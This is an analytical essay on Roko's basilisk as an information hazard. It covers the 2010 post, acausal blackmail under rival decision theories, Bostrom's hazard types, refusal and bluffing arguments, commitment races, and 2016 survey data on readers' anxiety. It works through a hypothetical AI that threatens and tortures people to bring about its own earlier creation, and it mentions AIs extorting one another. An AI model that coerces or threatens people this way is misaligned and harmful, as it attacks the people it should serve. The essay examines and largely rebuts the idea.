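# Roko's basilisk as an information hazard: is the idea itself dangerous?

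## The argument, and what counts as an information hazard

Roko's basilisk is the argument that a future superintelligent AI would have reason to punish people who knew it might exist and did not help to create it. A user called Roko posted the argument in July 2010 on LessWrong, a community blog that the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky had founded the year before. The name, which came later, refers to the basilisk of legend, a reptile that kills with a glance. The science fiction writer David Langford extended the word in his 1988 story "BLIT" to mean something that harms whoever perceives it. The argument itself would be a basilisk in this sense, because hearing it would give the AI a reason to punish someone who had been a bystander.

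Yudkowsky deleted the post and banned the topic, and the argument has had a reputation as forbidden knowledge ever since. Whether it deserves that reputation depends partly on what Roko argued, which many retellings get wrong, and partly on what counts as a dangerous idea.

### Roko's post

Roko wrote two linked posts. In *Public Choice and the Altruist's Burden* he complained that markets pay people to benefit others, so even selfish people do it, but nobody pays the donor to an efficient charity. Part of the complaint was about relationships, according to the RationalWiki article *Roko's basilisk*, an unsympathetic but detailed account. Some donors to the Singularity Institute, the AI research organisation behind LessWrong, had partners who threatened to leave them for giving away too much of the couple's money.

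His second post went up a day later, on 23 July, under the title "Solutions to the Altruist's burden: the Quantum Billionaire Trick". The passage that became famous runs roughly as follows, with some of the reasoning filled in:

1. Suppose that things go well, and an intelligence explosion leaves a single benevolent superintelligent AI in charge of the world.

2. Suppose also that this AI pursues humanity's coherent extrapolated volition. This was Yudkowsky's early proposal that an AI should aim at what humanity would want if it knew more and reasoned better.

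3. People die every day that the AI does not exist (more than 150,000 of them, by RationalWiki's figure), and it could have saved them. So the AI has a moral reason to favour whatever would have brought it into being sooner.

4. Donors in 2010 could bring the date forward, and they would give more if they expected to suffer for holding back.

5. The AI may therefore have precommitted, that is, bound itself in advance, to punish everyone who knew about existential risks (threats to humanity's survival or its long-term potential) but "didn't give 100% of their disposable incomes" to reducing them.

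Roko granted that this would be unjust, but thought it "the kind of unjust thing that is oh-so-very utilitarian". He feared that people who had ignored the problem would enjoy the future, while perhaps the less generous half of those who had tried to help would find it "a living hell". If any of them had died by then, the AI would punish simulations of them instead. The threat to punish a simulation deters only people who regard a faithful copy of themselves as themselves, a view that Yudkowsky had defended on the blog.

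The "trick" in the title was meant to let a donor keep her side of the bargain for the price of a lottery ticket. On the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, every possible outcome happens in some branch of reality, so a donor who buys a ticket and firmly resolves to give away any winnings does give away a fortune in some branch. When a commenter asked Roko whether he was really doing this, he answered "sure".

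### Alice and Bob

The fifth step looks weakest. A future punishment cannot change what someone donated in 2010, so the AI seems to have no reason to carry it out. Roko's answer came from decision theory, the study of how a rational agent should choose.

Causal decision theory holds that an agent should choose by what its act will physically cause. It is the most popular view among working decision theorists, but the prisoner's dilemma is an awkward case for it. LessWrong's reference article on the basilisk gives a version in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gets $10. If both defect, each gets $1. If only one defects, the defector gets $15 and the other player gets nothing. If the players are exact copies of each other, they will certainly choose alike. But an agent that follows causal decision theory reasons that its own choice cannot alter its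 copy's, and that defecting pays more whatever the copy does, $15 rather than $10 if the copy cooperates and $1 rather than nothing if it defects. So the agent defects, its copy defects for the same reason, and each gets $1.

Timeless decision theory is Yudkowsky's proposal that an agent should choose as if it were determining the output of its decision procedure wherever that procedure runs or someone accurately models it. The two copies would then get $10 each if they cooperate or $1 each if they don't, so they cooperate. They don't need to communicate, only to know how the other decides, so in principle this would work equally well if they existed a century apart.

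Roko noticed that the same link also seems to make threats possible. Suppose Alice knows the exact program of a later agent, Bob, who does not exist yet, and is certain that it will one day run. Bob is programmed to produce things Alice likes if she left him a large sum of money, and things she dislikes if she did not.

If Bob follows causal decision theory, Alice can safely keep her money. By the time Bob exists, she has either paid or not, and punishing her would only waste his resources. Alice can see from his program that he would not punish her. Timeless decision theory seems to change the outcome. When Alice predicts Bob, she in effect runs his decision procedure in her head, and the procedure gives the same result there as it does in Bob. If that result is to punish people who do not pay, Alice foresees the punishment and pays. Bob gets the money even though he never sent her a message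 and did not exist when she decided. A threat like this, which works only because its target predicts it, is called acausal blackmail.

Roko's post puts an AI that pursues coherent extrapolated volition in Bob's place, a LessWrong reader in Alice's, and the reader's disposable income in place of the money. Most of the blog's users rejected the argument, mainly because an AI that already exists would gain nothing by carrying out the threat. Yudkowsky also doubted that any human could know enough about a future AI to be in Alice's position.

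### Why knowledge mattered, and what Roko wanted

Acausal blackmail can work only on people who foresee it. Someone who has never thought about future AIs has no model of what one would do, so her choices do not depend on the AI's, and a policy of punishing her would not have made her donate more. In Roko's post, knowing about existential risk exposes a person to punishment, and thinking about the punishment makes her position worse. Roko claimed that the AI would particularly target people who had considered the argument, because they had a better chance of simulating its reasoning. He added that donors who gave more out of fear would be more likely to be targeted. According to RationalWiki, commenters complained to Roko that he had raised their risk by letting them read the post.

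Roko presented the argument as a reason not to build an AI on coherent extrapolated volition. He claimed that such an AI may torment the very people who worked for it, so a system designed to serve human values would end up violating them. In the comments he proposed replacing coherent extrapolated volition with "something that can't use negative incentives on x-risk reducers". When another user objected that threats of torture would bring a mob to the Singularity Institute's gates rather than more money, Roko sided with the mob. Many retellings, including the opening of RationalWiki's article, instead present the argument as an appeal for funds or as a futurist Pascal's wager, in which a prudent person obeys because the possible punishment is so large.

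The lottery ticket complicates this a little, because it is a way of paying. But it was a cheap way out for donors who already felt threatened, and a fundraiser would not tell donors that buying a lottery ticket is enough.

### Bostrom's information hazards

The Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom defined an information hazard in *Information Hazards* (2011) as a risk that arises from spreading, or possibly spreading, "(true) information that may cause harm or enable some agent to cause harm". The same definition appears in a draft of the paper (Bostrom, 2009) that was online by December 2009, seven months before Roko's post, so he did not devise the concept with Roko in mind. He did not try to estimate how common or serious such harms are. Calling something an information hazard means that it could do harm by spreading, but leaves open whether the risk is large enough to care about.

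Bostrom classifies information hazards by how the information is transferred and by its effect. In the first classification, information can be transferred as specific data, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen, or as a general idea, such as using fission to make a bomb. It can also do harm because someone draws attention to what is already public, because people imitate a template, because a statement signals something about the person who makes it, or because a vivid account evokes thoughts or feelings that a dry one would not. The second classification separates gains to an adversary, damage to social norms and markets, irrationality and error, the loss of valuable states such as peace of mind, and risks from information technology and from technological development in general. Roko's basilisk belongs under several headings in both classifications.

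The closest match to the argument as Roko gave it is what Bostrom calls a commitment hazard, where learning something weakens a person's ability to commit credibly to a course of action. His example is ordinary blackmail, which works only if the target believes the blackmailer has damaging information about her. Bostrom adds the game of chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who blindfolds himself has an advantage, because he can no longer reliably swerve at the last moment and his opponent knows it. A person who has never heard of Roko's basilisk is like the blindfolded driver, because she can't give in to a threat she doesn't know about. Once she has heard of it, she needs resolve to hold out.

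Bostrom also describes a knowing-too-much hazard, in which knowing something makes a person a target. After Stalin's second wife died, apparently by suicide, officials gave the cause as appendicitis, and people who knew otherwise were in grave danger. Two doctors who had refused to sign the false death certificate were later executed after a trial on an allegedly unrelated matter. Roko's basilisk would pose a similar hazard only if the AI really would single out the people who knew about it.

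An idea can be an ideological hazard without any such AI. Bostrom uses the term for harm that happens when an idea interacts with other ideas people already hold, even if nobody intends any harm. He imagines a man who believes that a scripture is literally true and does whatever it commands. The scripture contains the line "Thou shalt drink sea water", which the man has not yet read. If someone shows it to him, he will drink sea water. Roko's argument could similarly harm a person who feels obliged to act on any argument she cannot refute. She might give away money she needs, even though no AI will ever check whether she did.

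Bostrom uses the term "psychological reaction hazard" for information that lowers a person's well-being by causing sadness, disappointment or some other psychological effect, even if she does not act on it. His example is a dying mother whose son has been killed in a distant war. She will spend her last days in despair if the letter with the news arrives quickly, but die in peace if it is late. Roko himself mentioned that someone at the Singularity Institute had had nightmares about the punishment. The way the idea is presented probably matters too, as Bostrom's category of evocation suggests. For example, a reader may react differently to Slate's 2014 article, headlined "The Most Terrifying Thought Experiment of All Time", than to a table of payoffs.

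The remaining two types concern the effects of publicity. An attention hazard arises when someone points to a potent idea that was already "known". Roko's materials were largely public. RationalWiki's article traces the notion of acausal blackmail to a March 2010 post by the researcher Stuart Armstrong, and Yudkowsky had written about both of the theories involved. Roko combined these ideas in public. That would matter if some repaired version of the argument worked, and Yudkowsky later cited fear of "some unknown variant" as a reason for deleting the post.

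Finally, a signaling hazard is a risk to reputation. Bostrom observes that people who work on topics that attract crackpots suffer undeserved damage, and that society loses research because serious academics avoid those topics. The basilisk can harm the reputations of people who never believed it. Critics of LessWrong have often cited it as evidence that the site's users hold wrong-headed beliefs, although most of those users rejected the argument. LessWrong's contributors concede that ideas this odd may drive conventional computer scientists away from the problem of controlling advanced AI.

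### The condition that the information be true

Bostrom deliberately excluded the harms of false information from his paper. Many of them are obvious, he wrote, as when someone wrongly believes that a carcinogenic drug is safe. If Roko's argument is unsound, and no AI will punish anyone for having heard it, then its conclusion is false and, under a strict reading of Bostrom's definition, is not an information hazard, however much trouble it causes.

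The sea-water case shows that true information about a false idea can cause harm. Bostrom notes that the commandment to drink sea water is presumably false, but the man learns something true, which is that his scripture contains it. Similarly, it is true that an argument exists with Roko's premises and conclusion, that Roko posted it in earnest, and that the blog's founder reacted with alarm. A reader who learns only these truths can still come to harm because she already believes something false or doesn't know the objections. Bostrom allows for both when he explains ideological hazard in terms of "false beliefs or incomplete knowledge".

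Without some limit, this would make the condition useless, since anyone can restate a falsehood as a true report that somebody asserted it. A reasonable limit is to ask where the error came from. The man in Bostrom's example had his mistaken view of scripture before anyone showed him the line, and the line did not give him a false belief about what scripture contains. A LessWrong reader in 2010 was in much the same position if she found timeless decision theory persuasive, thought of a copy of herself as herself, and had not yet seen a rebuttal. But if someone reads in a careless article that AI experts expect to be punished, the article has misinformed her, and her case falls outside Bostrom's category even if her fear is just as bad.

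None of this supports the commitment hazard or the knowing-too-much hazard. Those apply only if the threat is real, which requires Roko's argument, or some variant of it, to be sound.

### Dangerous to whom, and in what way

LessWrong's contributors define a basilisk more loosely than Bostrom defines an information hazard. The information need not be true, but it must harm or endanger the people who hear it. A pathogen's genome does not meet this definition, because reading it endangers only the people whom the reader or someone else might infect. With Roko's basilisk, the person who learns the argument is the one at risk. This makes the ethics of sharing it unusual, because a listener cannot give informed consent to hearing the argument until she has heard most of it. Other people are harmed only indirectly, for instance if a frightened reader gives away money that her family depends on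 or uses the threat to pressure her friends.

The same contributors also write that Roko's basilisk "was never genuinely dangerous". That may well be true of the AI's threat, but "dangerous" has at least three senses here, and each needs its own evidence. First, knowing the argument might expose a person to punishment by a future AI. Whether it does is a question about decision theory and about how much a person can know of such a system. Second, the idea might distress people who read it. For this sense, the soundness of the argument matters much less than how many readers it has frightened, how badly and for how long. Third, the idea might lead people and groups to behave harmfully, either because they believe the argument or because they are trying to stop others from hearing it. The idea could be dangerous in the last two senses even if no AI ever carries out the threat.

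## Theory: could knowing the argument expose anyone to punishment?

Roko's argument works only if a person's knowing about the idea gives a future AI a new reason to punish her. The objections to this vary in strength, and the most obvious one is among the weakest. Most of them go back to Yudkowsky, who made one in the comments under Roko's post in 2010 and three more in a 2014 Reddit reply that LessWrong's article on the basilisk quotes at length.

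### Punishment comes too late to help

Most LessWrong users objected in 2010 that an AI gains nothing by punishing anyone once it exists. Under causal decision theory, this objection is enough to show that knowing the argument exposes no one to punishment.

Yudkowsky thought the objection less decisive than it looks. Anyone who thinks that two copies of an agent should cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma already accepts that a choice can matter through something other than its effects. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) offers a closer parallel, the transparent Newcomb problem, to illustrate a successor to timeless decision theory. An agent sees two transparent boxes. Box A holds $1,000. A predictor who is right 99% of the time put $1 million in box B if he predicted that she would take only box B on seeing it full, and otherwise left it empty. She sees that box B is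 full. A causal decision theorist takes both boxes, since the money is already there. A functional decision theorist takes only box B, because people who would take both rarely see it full. On average, a policy of taking only box B when it is full earns about $990,000, and a policy of taking both earns about $11,000.

An AI that reasons like this may give something up for the sake of an outcome that is already settled. Its existence corresponds to the full box, and its early supporters correspond to the predictor, who fills the box only after foreseeing what the AI will do. So the objection works against an AI that follows causal decision theory, but it may fail against one that follows a different theory.

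Yudkowsky also thought it obvious that an AI pursuing coherent extrapolated volition would never torture anyone for this, since torture and blackmail go against ordinary human values. That seems a good reply to Roko's original scenario, but it doesn't apply to an AI with other goals.

### What a person can know about a future AI

The predictor in the Newcomb problem is right 99% of the time, and in the basilisk a human being has to be the predictor. A superintelligent AI might well reconstruct a lot about people who lived in 2010, but that would not be enough, because the AI gains from punishing only if people's choices depended on what it would really do. Yudkowsky wrote in 2014 that "literally nobody on Earth, including me" knew enough to get into that position, even on purpose. Vaguely imagining a future AI is not enough to strike a specific, conditional deal with it, and the LessWrong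 moderator Raemon guesses in *Worrying less about acausal extortion* (2023) that modeling one well enough to do so would take at least a planet-sized brain.

The best reply is that so much detail may be unnecessary. Raemon's own post quotes the AI researcher Andrew Critch, who expects advanced agents to reach acausal agreements through short proofs about each other, because simulations take so much computation. The LessWrong user Horosphere makes a similar claim about people in *Roko's Basilisk may work on humans*, an April 2026 post that defends a modified version of the argument. Horosphere says that most of a superintelligent mind has no bearing on whether it punishes anyone, and that the relevant reasoning is simple enough for a human to follow.

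This reply conflates following an argument that some AI might use with knowing that the AI which eventually exists will act on it. A person can easily follow the argument, but to be in Alice's position she would also need that knowledge. Critch's short proofs would have to start from facts about how the other agent decides, and nobody has such facts about an AI that does not exist yet.

### Bluffing is cheaper

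The AI would do best if people believed its threat and it never carried out the punishment. Yudkowsky compares this to defecting in the prisoner's dilemma, since the AI gets the donations without spending resources on punishment. Two AIs that knew each other very well, and badly wanted to cooperate, might be able to rule out such cheating. A human would have to make an extraordinary effort to rule it out, and succeeding would only give a blackmailer a reason to hurt her.

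A defender can answer that a bluff fails against anyone who can detect it, so an AI that wants such a person's help must be one that really punishes. A commenter on Raemon's post suggested that the argument needs less than this, because punishing might be worthwhile even if it made compliance only slightly more likely.

An illustrative example, with invented numbers, shows how slight the difference could be. Suppose that one person's compliance is worth 100 to the AI and that punishing her for refusing costs it 1. She complies with probability p if the AI would really punish her, and with probability q if it would not. An AI that punishes pays the cost only when she refuses, so it can expect 100p − (1 − p). An AI that does not punish can expect 100q. Punishing therefore pays only if

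100(p − q) > 1 − p.

| The target | p | q | Expected gain if the AI punishes | Expected gain if it does not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| always sees through a bluff | 5% | 0% | 4.05 | 0 |
| sometimes sees through a bluff | 5% | 4.5% | 4.05 | 4.5 |
| cannot tell the difference | 5% | 5% | 4.05 | 5 |
| always refuses | 0% | 0% | −1 | 0 |

If q is zero, punishing is worthwhile for the AI once p passes 1/101, or about 1%. The AI's loss from punishing is therefore a weak defence by itself. If the target cannot tell the two kinds of AI apart, p equals q, and punishing is never worthwhile unless she is certain to comply, in which case there is nobody to punish.

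In the cases in between, a small gap between p and q can make punishment worthwhile. When p is 5%, a gap of just under one percentage point is enough. A defender of the argument would add that a ratio of 100 to 1 is far too low, because existing a day sooner might be worth vastly more to a superintelligent AI than what it would give up to punish one person. If the ratio were a billion to one, a gap of about one in a billion would be enough. So the knowledge obstacle rules out punishment only if it shrinks the gap to zero or very close to it.

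There is fairly good reason to think it does. A reader of Roko's post knows about the future AI only from the post and her own reflections on it, and both would be the same whether or not the AI that eventually exists punishes people. So if the post frightens her, p and q go up together.

Horosphere replies that logic could connect the two. If the AI and the human follow the same argument, it is sound for both or neither, so if the AI can discard it, the human was wrong to accept it. That may be true, but it supports the sceptic, because a person who wrongly concludes that she will be punished fears an AI that has no reason to punish her.

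### Refusing to give in

The last row of the table describes a target who refuses no matter what the AI would do. The AI loses 1 by punishing her and gains nothing. In 2010 Yudkowsky called it an obvious equilibrium to take part in beneficial acausal trades and "ignore all attempts at acausal blackmail". He would have left any worthwhile trades to a well-designed AI, which could also cancel out whatever blackmailers would gain.

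Researchers have since worked through several cases of this kind. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) describes a researcher who has the source code of a wealthy AI agent and can predict it perfectly. He can release a computer virus that will cost each of them at least $150 million unless the agent pays him $100 million within a day. He does not want to lose money, so he will release the virus only if he is confident that the agent will pay. An agent that follows causal decision theory would pay once the virus was out, because it would lose more by refusing, so the researcher releases it. An agent that follows updateless decision theory, devised by the cryptographer Wei Dai, chooses the best overall policy before taking its observations into account. The best policy here is to refuse, and because the researcher foresees this, he does not release the virus.

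A variant that Soares and Fallenstein call retro blackmail is more relevant to someone who has already read Roko's post and fears that it is too late to precommit. In this variant, the researcher gets the agent's original code before the agent has a chance to precommit. An agent that follows causal decision theory sees no point in precommitting afterward, since the researcher's prediction rests on an old copy that the agent can no longer affect. An updateless agent precommits anyway, because the old copy reasons the same way and would make the same decision. By this reasoning, resolving to refuse is as useful after hearing the threat as before, which makes Bostrom's commitment hazard much less of a concern. But people are not updateless agents, and someone can agree that refusing is the best policy and still give in when frightened.

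Functional decision theory does not always recommend refusing blackmail, either. In the problem that Yudkowsky and Soares discuss, the demand is $1,000 and the threatened loss is $1 million. If the blackmailer mistakes a refuser for a payer 0.09% of the time, refusing costs $900 on average, so the agent refuses. If the error rate is 0.11%, refusing costs $1,100 on average, so the agent pays. (The paper prints 0.011%, apparently a slip, since refusing would then cost only $110.) The break-even rate is the demand divided by the threatened loss, which is 0.1% here.

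This is awkward for the refusal policy, because the basilisk threatens something far worse than the loss of a person's disposable income. The worse the threat, the smaller the risk of mistaken punishment a refuser can accept. If the punishment were a billion times as bad as complying, she would need the AI to err in fewer than one in a billion cases. A superintelligent AI might be that accurate, but nobody can guarantee it. However, the calculation assumes that complying would keep her safe, and she has little reason to believe that.

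### Rival demands

Pascal argued that a prudent person should live as a believer, because the possible reward is infinite and the sacrifice is small. A standard objection is that there are many possible gods, and some might punish people for worshipping the wrong one. The anthropologist Beth Singler examines how the basilisk draws on older religious arguments in *Roko's Basilisk or Pascal's?*. The same objection applies to the basilisk, because for any AI that would punish people for not helping it, one can imagine a rival that would punish them for doing so. As a commenter puts it in the LessWrong discussion *(Why) Does the Basilisk Argument fail?*, nobody can tell "which god to bet on".

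One of Horosphere's two replies is that the basilisk is much less arbitrary than Pascal's god, since it would be a product of this planet and might arrive within decades. This is partly right, because people have far better evidence that a superintelligent AI is coming than that any particular god exists. But that evidence does little to show what the AI would want from them. The AIs in the two best-known versions of the argument already have conflicting demands. Roko's AI punishes people who did not give enough to reduce existential risk. Horosphere's AI wants to exist as soon as possible, whether or not it shares human values, so work on safety might count against a person.

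The other reply is that AIs capable of acausal bargaining could agree to stop making opposite demands. If so, they might also agree not to threaten anyone. Critch expects something like a society of such agents, with its own norms. Yudkowsky argues that rational agents should oppose anyone who threatens others with whatever those others most dislike, because no rational agent wants to live among such threats. Horosphere worries that these norms would protect only minds sophisticated enough to take part in the bargaining, much as people leave animals out of their agreements.

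Probably no one can settle this today. The possible demands may not cancel out exactly, so the objection doesn't prove that compliance is pointless. It does mean that someone who complies out of fear is guessing which AI to please.

### Who would be at risk

In a 2014 *Slate* article, David Auerbach claimed that the basilisk poses no threat to people who do not accept the theories behind it. He wrote that for someone committed to timeless decision theory, thinking about the trade "literally makes it more likely to happen".

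In fact, only the AI needs an unusual decision theory, since otherwise it has no motive to carry out the threat. If the target were certain that the AI would punish her for refusing, causal decision theory would tell her to donate, because donating now would cause her to escape punishment later. In the blackmail problems above, agents that follow causal decision theory pay, while functional and updateless agents refuse, at least when the blackmailer predicts accurately. Accepting one of these newer theories may even protect a person a little.

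Acceptance alone would not put the reader in danger. She would also have to predict a particular AI well enough for her choice to depend on what it would do, and be disposed to give in. Auerbach included something like the second condition when he wrote that the reader must commit to the deal, but he left out the first, which no human is known to meet.

His claim better explains who finds the argument believable. Horosphere recalls dismissing the basilisk on causal grounds, though with some unease, and then learning about functional decision theory, "at which point it made sense". Interest in such theories isn't confined to one blog. Academics still disagree about how to handle Newcomb's problem and similar problems, as Rob Bensinger points out in *A few misconceptions surrounding Roko's basilisk*.

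### What remains open

Horosphere's main complaint is that LessWrong's users agree that the basilisk fails but not on why, and that none of their objections is decisive. This is a fair description of the debate, but it doesn't easily follow that people should take the threat seriously. The argument works only if the AI has the right decision theory, the target can predict the AI, the AI would actually carry out the punishment, and the target can identify the AI's demand and would give in to it. Each of these conditions is doubtful. Several of the doubts depend on how little people know about future AIs, so it would be a mistake to multiply the conditions' probabilities as if they were independent.

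Horosphere also argues that a bad enough punishment is worth avoiding even if it is very unlikely. But the same argument could apply to the very small chance that some other AI punishes people for complying.

Someone might still repair the argument. Yudkowsky gave this as a reason for his reluctance to publish his objections in 2014, and said he was withholding others. Nobody can assess the unpublished objections, so they should not count for much. *(Why) Does the Basilisk Argument fail?* attempts a repair that doesn't rely on blackmail. It suggests that a person wondering whether to obey may already be in a simulation, run by someone who did obey and who punishes those who refuse. If one person in 10,000 ever considers the question in the ordinary world, but nearly everyone does in a universe full of such simulations, then considering it favours the simulation hypothesis by a factor of 10,000.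 The paper concedes that the same reasoning would favour any hypothesis that fills the universe with people thinking one's exact thoughts. The factor of 10,000 also proves little without an estimate of how likely the hypothesis was to begin with, and the argument assumes that a powerful agent has already been persuaded to obey.

According to LessWrong, nobody has formally shown that decision theories like Yudkowsky's and Dai's give in to blackmail, but nobody has worked out a general equilibrium free of blackmail either. Soares and Fallenstein describe a version of updateless decision theory that provably refuses in the retro blackmail case. It searches for a proof that some policy leads to the best outcome, and finds one for refusing. However, it relies on an idealised device that determines whether such a proof exists, which no real computer could do in general.

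It can also lose to a simpler opponent. In one game, two players each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player receives that many dollars from their own number; otherwise both get nothing. A human who has heard that the algorithm is a superb predictor writes 9. The algorithm predicts this and writes 1, since any higher number would leave it with nothing. This counts against the idea that a good decision theory can never be forced into a bad deal. But it is mildly reassuring about the basilisk, because the better predictor gives way, and a superintelligent AI would be a better predictor than a person.

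Two AIs might each try to be the stubborn player. *The Commitment Races problem* (Kokotajlo, 2019) warns that agents who care about outcomes may rush to commit themselves before others do, sometimes with disastrous results. Yudkowsky thinks that sensible agents can avoid this. If $5 is a fair share and someone demands $6, he would agree with a probability slightly below 5/6, so that the demand would earn slightly less on average than asking for the fair $5. Others are less sure. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) argued that an agent can easily resist acausal influence by not simulating its rival until it has committed itself, but that claim was withdrawn within days because of a possibly fatal flaw.

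Recent research on these problems mostly concerns AIs dealing with one another. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) warns that an AI able to make credible promises may also be able to make credible threats. The Center on Long-Term Risk, which studies how to prevent conflict between powerful AIs, worries that such commitments could lock in incompatible demands. Simulation can help agents trust each other, but *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) reports that Kovarik and colleagues found in 2023 that it can also leave them worse off by making new threats possible.

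A lack of knowledge protects people from Roko's AI, but AIs that can read each other's code might not have that protection. One commenter on Raemon's post agreed that acausal extortion between humans and AIs probably does not work, but was "pretty worried" about what happens after advanced AI exists. Threats between AIs would not depend on whether anyone had read Roko's post.

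## Surveys and case reports: has the idea harmed its readers?

Roko's basilisk has distressed some readers, a harm that Bostrom would call a psychological reaction hazard. The most useful figures come from a 2016 survey of LessWrong's wider community. There are also reports, mostly second-hand, about a few individuals.

### The 2016 survey

The survey ran from 24 March to 1 May 2016 and drew 3,083 respondents, according to the *2016 LessWrong Diaspora Survey Analysis*. The "diaspora" was the people and blogs that grew up around LessWrong. Only 13% of those who answered a question about it still read LessWrong regularly, while 64% regularly read Slate Star Codex, the blog of the psychiatrist Scott Alexander.

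The organiser gave the basilisk a whole section of the survey because one or two questions would have left too much room for speculation. Of the 2,077 people who said whether they knew the thought experiment, 1,521 (73%) did. About 1,500 to 1,600 people answered each question about its effects.

Of 1,606 respondents, 142 (8.8%) had felt anxiety about the basilisk, and another 189 (11.8%) had felt it "only because I worry about everything". Together, these groups made up about one in five respondents, but the question's wording would count even a second's unease. Of 1,611 respondents, 89 (5.5%) were worried about it when surveyed, and 60 of those said that they worried about everything. The organiser suspected that a few people had become uneasy from seeing the words "basilisk" and "worry" throughout the page.

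Another question asked for the longest time that people had spent worrying, which says more about severity:

| Longest time spent worrying | Respondents | Share of all 1,518 | Share of the 804 who had worried |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 714 | 47.0% | – |
| A few seconds to an hour | 711 | 46.8% | 88.4% |
| A day to a week | 80 | 5.3% | 10.0% |
| A month or more | 13 | 0.9% | 1.6% |

Among respondents who had worried, 88% did so for no more than an hour and about 12% for longer. The published analysis gives the first figure as 93.8%, which would put the second at about 6%, but 93.8% is the share of all respondents, including those who never worried.

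On the other hand, the idea probably frightened fewer than 804 respondents. Only 331 reported any anxiety, so at least 473 of the 804 who said how long they had worried did not report anxiety. Many of those who answered "a few seconds" or "a minute" may have meant only that they stopped to consider whether there was anything to worry about.

The 13 people who reported worrying for a month or more are harder to dismiss. Six of them chose nine months or longer. If they answered honestly, the idea caused lasting distress to nearly 1% of the people who answered the question. But a few of them may have been joking. Seven respondents claimed to have read all of a story that the organiser had listed as a decoy, and a few such people could change a figure this small.

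### Belief and fear

Far fewer people fully accepted the argument than felt uneasy about it. Of 1,469 respondents, 75 (5.1%) called it correct, 339 (23.1%) called it correct but thought, for other reasons, that its conclusions did not apply, and 1,055 (71.8%) rejected it.

Even 5% surprised the organiser, who had expected a couple of percent at most. Some of the 75 answers are certainly noise. Eight came from people who said elsewhere in the survey that they had heard of the basilisk but didn't know what it was. A few percent of the answers to any survey question also tend to be absurd, and the organiser regretted not asking whether Barack Obama is a hippopotamus as a control. Only about half of the 75 thought that arguments like this were dangerous for reasons of decision theory, which is strange if they really believed that knowing about a future AI would expose them to torture.

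Even if all 75 were sincere, at least 256 of the 331 people who had felt anxiety did not call the argument simply correct. Most of the anxious people were therefore not firm believers, and showing people that the argument fails may not be enough to calm them.

Asked about "Basilisk-like thought experiments" in general, 809 of about 1,500 respondents (53%) saw no danger in them. Of the 700 who saw some danger, 583 had a social danger in mind. Some thought a cult might use such ideas, for example, and 253 thought the ideas make everyone involved look foolish. Only 199 cited decision theory, and 136 of those also cited social reasons. A remark typical of the embarrassment, quoted in the discussion of the *2016 LessWrong Diaspora Survey Analysis*, calls the basilisk "silly and mildly off-putting".

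### Who worried

In his *Slate* article, Auerbach quoted a friend who called belief in the basilisk a "referendum on autism". The survey also asked about mental health, and autistic respondents were more likely than others to have felt anxiety about the basilisk. But the difference was much larger for people with anxiety disorders or obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD), a condition in which people have recurring unwanted thoughts and feel driven to perform rituals to relieve them. People with schizophrenia were less likely to have felt anxious, the opposite of what the organiser had expected, though this may only be because so few of them took part.

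The most likely explanation is that people already prone to anxiety react more strongly to a frightening idea. A one-time survey can't show whether the idea also made anyone's condition worse.

The answers about donations give a rough test of Bostrom's ideological hazard, in which a person harms herself by acting on an idea. If readers felt blackmailed, some should have given away a lot of money. People who called the argument correct were about twice as likely as others to have donated to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (formerly the Singularity Institute), as were people who had ever worried about the basilisk. But those who called it correct gave only about $6,600 between them, about 5% of the total and in line with their share of respondents. Among those who had worried, the most common donation was $10, while Roko's AI would have demanded their entire disposable income.

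The organiser warned that one false answer could distort the totals. People who worry about advanced AI in general are more likely both to support the institute and to find the basilisk disturbing, so the link does not show that fear of the basilisk led anyone to donate.

### Whom the survey could miss

The survey was voluntary, and the people whom the basilisk had hurt most may have had good reason not to take it. Someone who left the community in distress, or who avoids any mention of the idea, would probably never have seen the survey. The organiser looked for signs that people had skipped the section and found only eight who refused to say whether they had heard of the basilisk but answered the next section's question about depression. This is reassuring about the people who took the survey, but it isn't evidence about those who didn't.

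The results are also weak evidence about the general public. Readers of Slate Star Codex were unusually familiar with arguments about AI, which may have made the threat seem more plausible to them, but they were also more likely to know the objections. Someone who finds the basilisk in a magazine or a video may know neither the arguments nor the objections. Magazines and videos reach a much larger audience, so even a far lower rate of lasting distress could affect more people than the survey found.

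The figures are also ten years old. Superintelligent AI seemed much further off in 2016 than it does now, so the argument might be more frightening today. Horosphere's post from April 2026 at least suggests that the basilisk still troubles some people.

### Nightmares, regret and emails

The earliest report of distress comes from Roko. He wrote that one person at the Singularity Institute, who wished to remain anonymous, had been "severely worried by this, to the point of having terrible nightmares". Roko mentioned the nightmares to show that the threat could motivate people, so the story suited his argument. But Yudkowsky, who worked at the same institute, quoted the claim in his angry reply without disputing it, and gave the risk of nightmares as one reason for banning the post. The nightmares also came before the ban and the publicity, so the idea's reputation as forbidden knowledge did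 not cause them.

Roko later wrote that he wished he "had never learned about any of these ideas". This is first-hand evidence of regret, but it's unclear what he regretted. By then the site's founder had publicly called him an idiot and deleted his post, which would be enough to make most people wish they had never raised the subject. His regret may not have lasted. According to a second-hand account in a footnote to the survey results, Roko said in a 2015 conversation that people could trade with a future superintelligence for rewards as well as to avoid punishment.

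The third case involved more people. The editor who started RationalWiki's article on the basilisk recalled getting emails from LessWrong readers who were "obsessing and worried by the basilisk" although they could see the idea was silly. The ban prevented them from talking about it on LessWrong. The editor wrote the article because answering each reader separately took too much time, and reported no further emails after that. Perhaps the readers needed an explanation, or perhaps interest had faded.

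The editor did not say how many people had written, and RationalWiki is critical of LessWrong. But the emails are consistent with the survey, since both show people worrying about an argument they don't accept. The survey gives a rough idea of how common this worry was in one community, while the emails show what it was like for people who were severely affected. Neither supports the popular picture of a community living in terror. In 2014 one LessWrong user guessed that perhaps fewer than ten people who knew the argument believed it, and that a larger number avoided it just in case, because of how Yudkowsky had reacted.

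### Why a silly idea can be hard to drop

A vivid description can make something feel more likely without providing any evidence for it. Another LessWrong user compared the basilisk to the account of hell in James Joyce's *A Portrait of the Artist as a Young Man*. This user had always thought the existence of hell absurdly improbable, but it felt more probable after they read Joyce's description.

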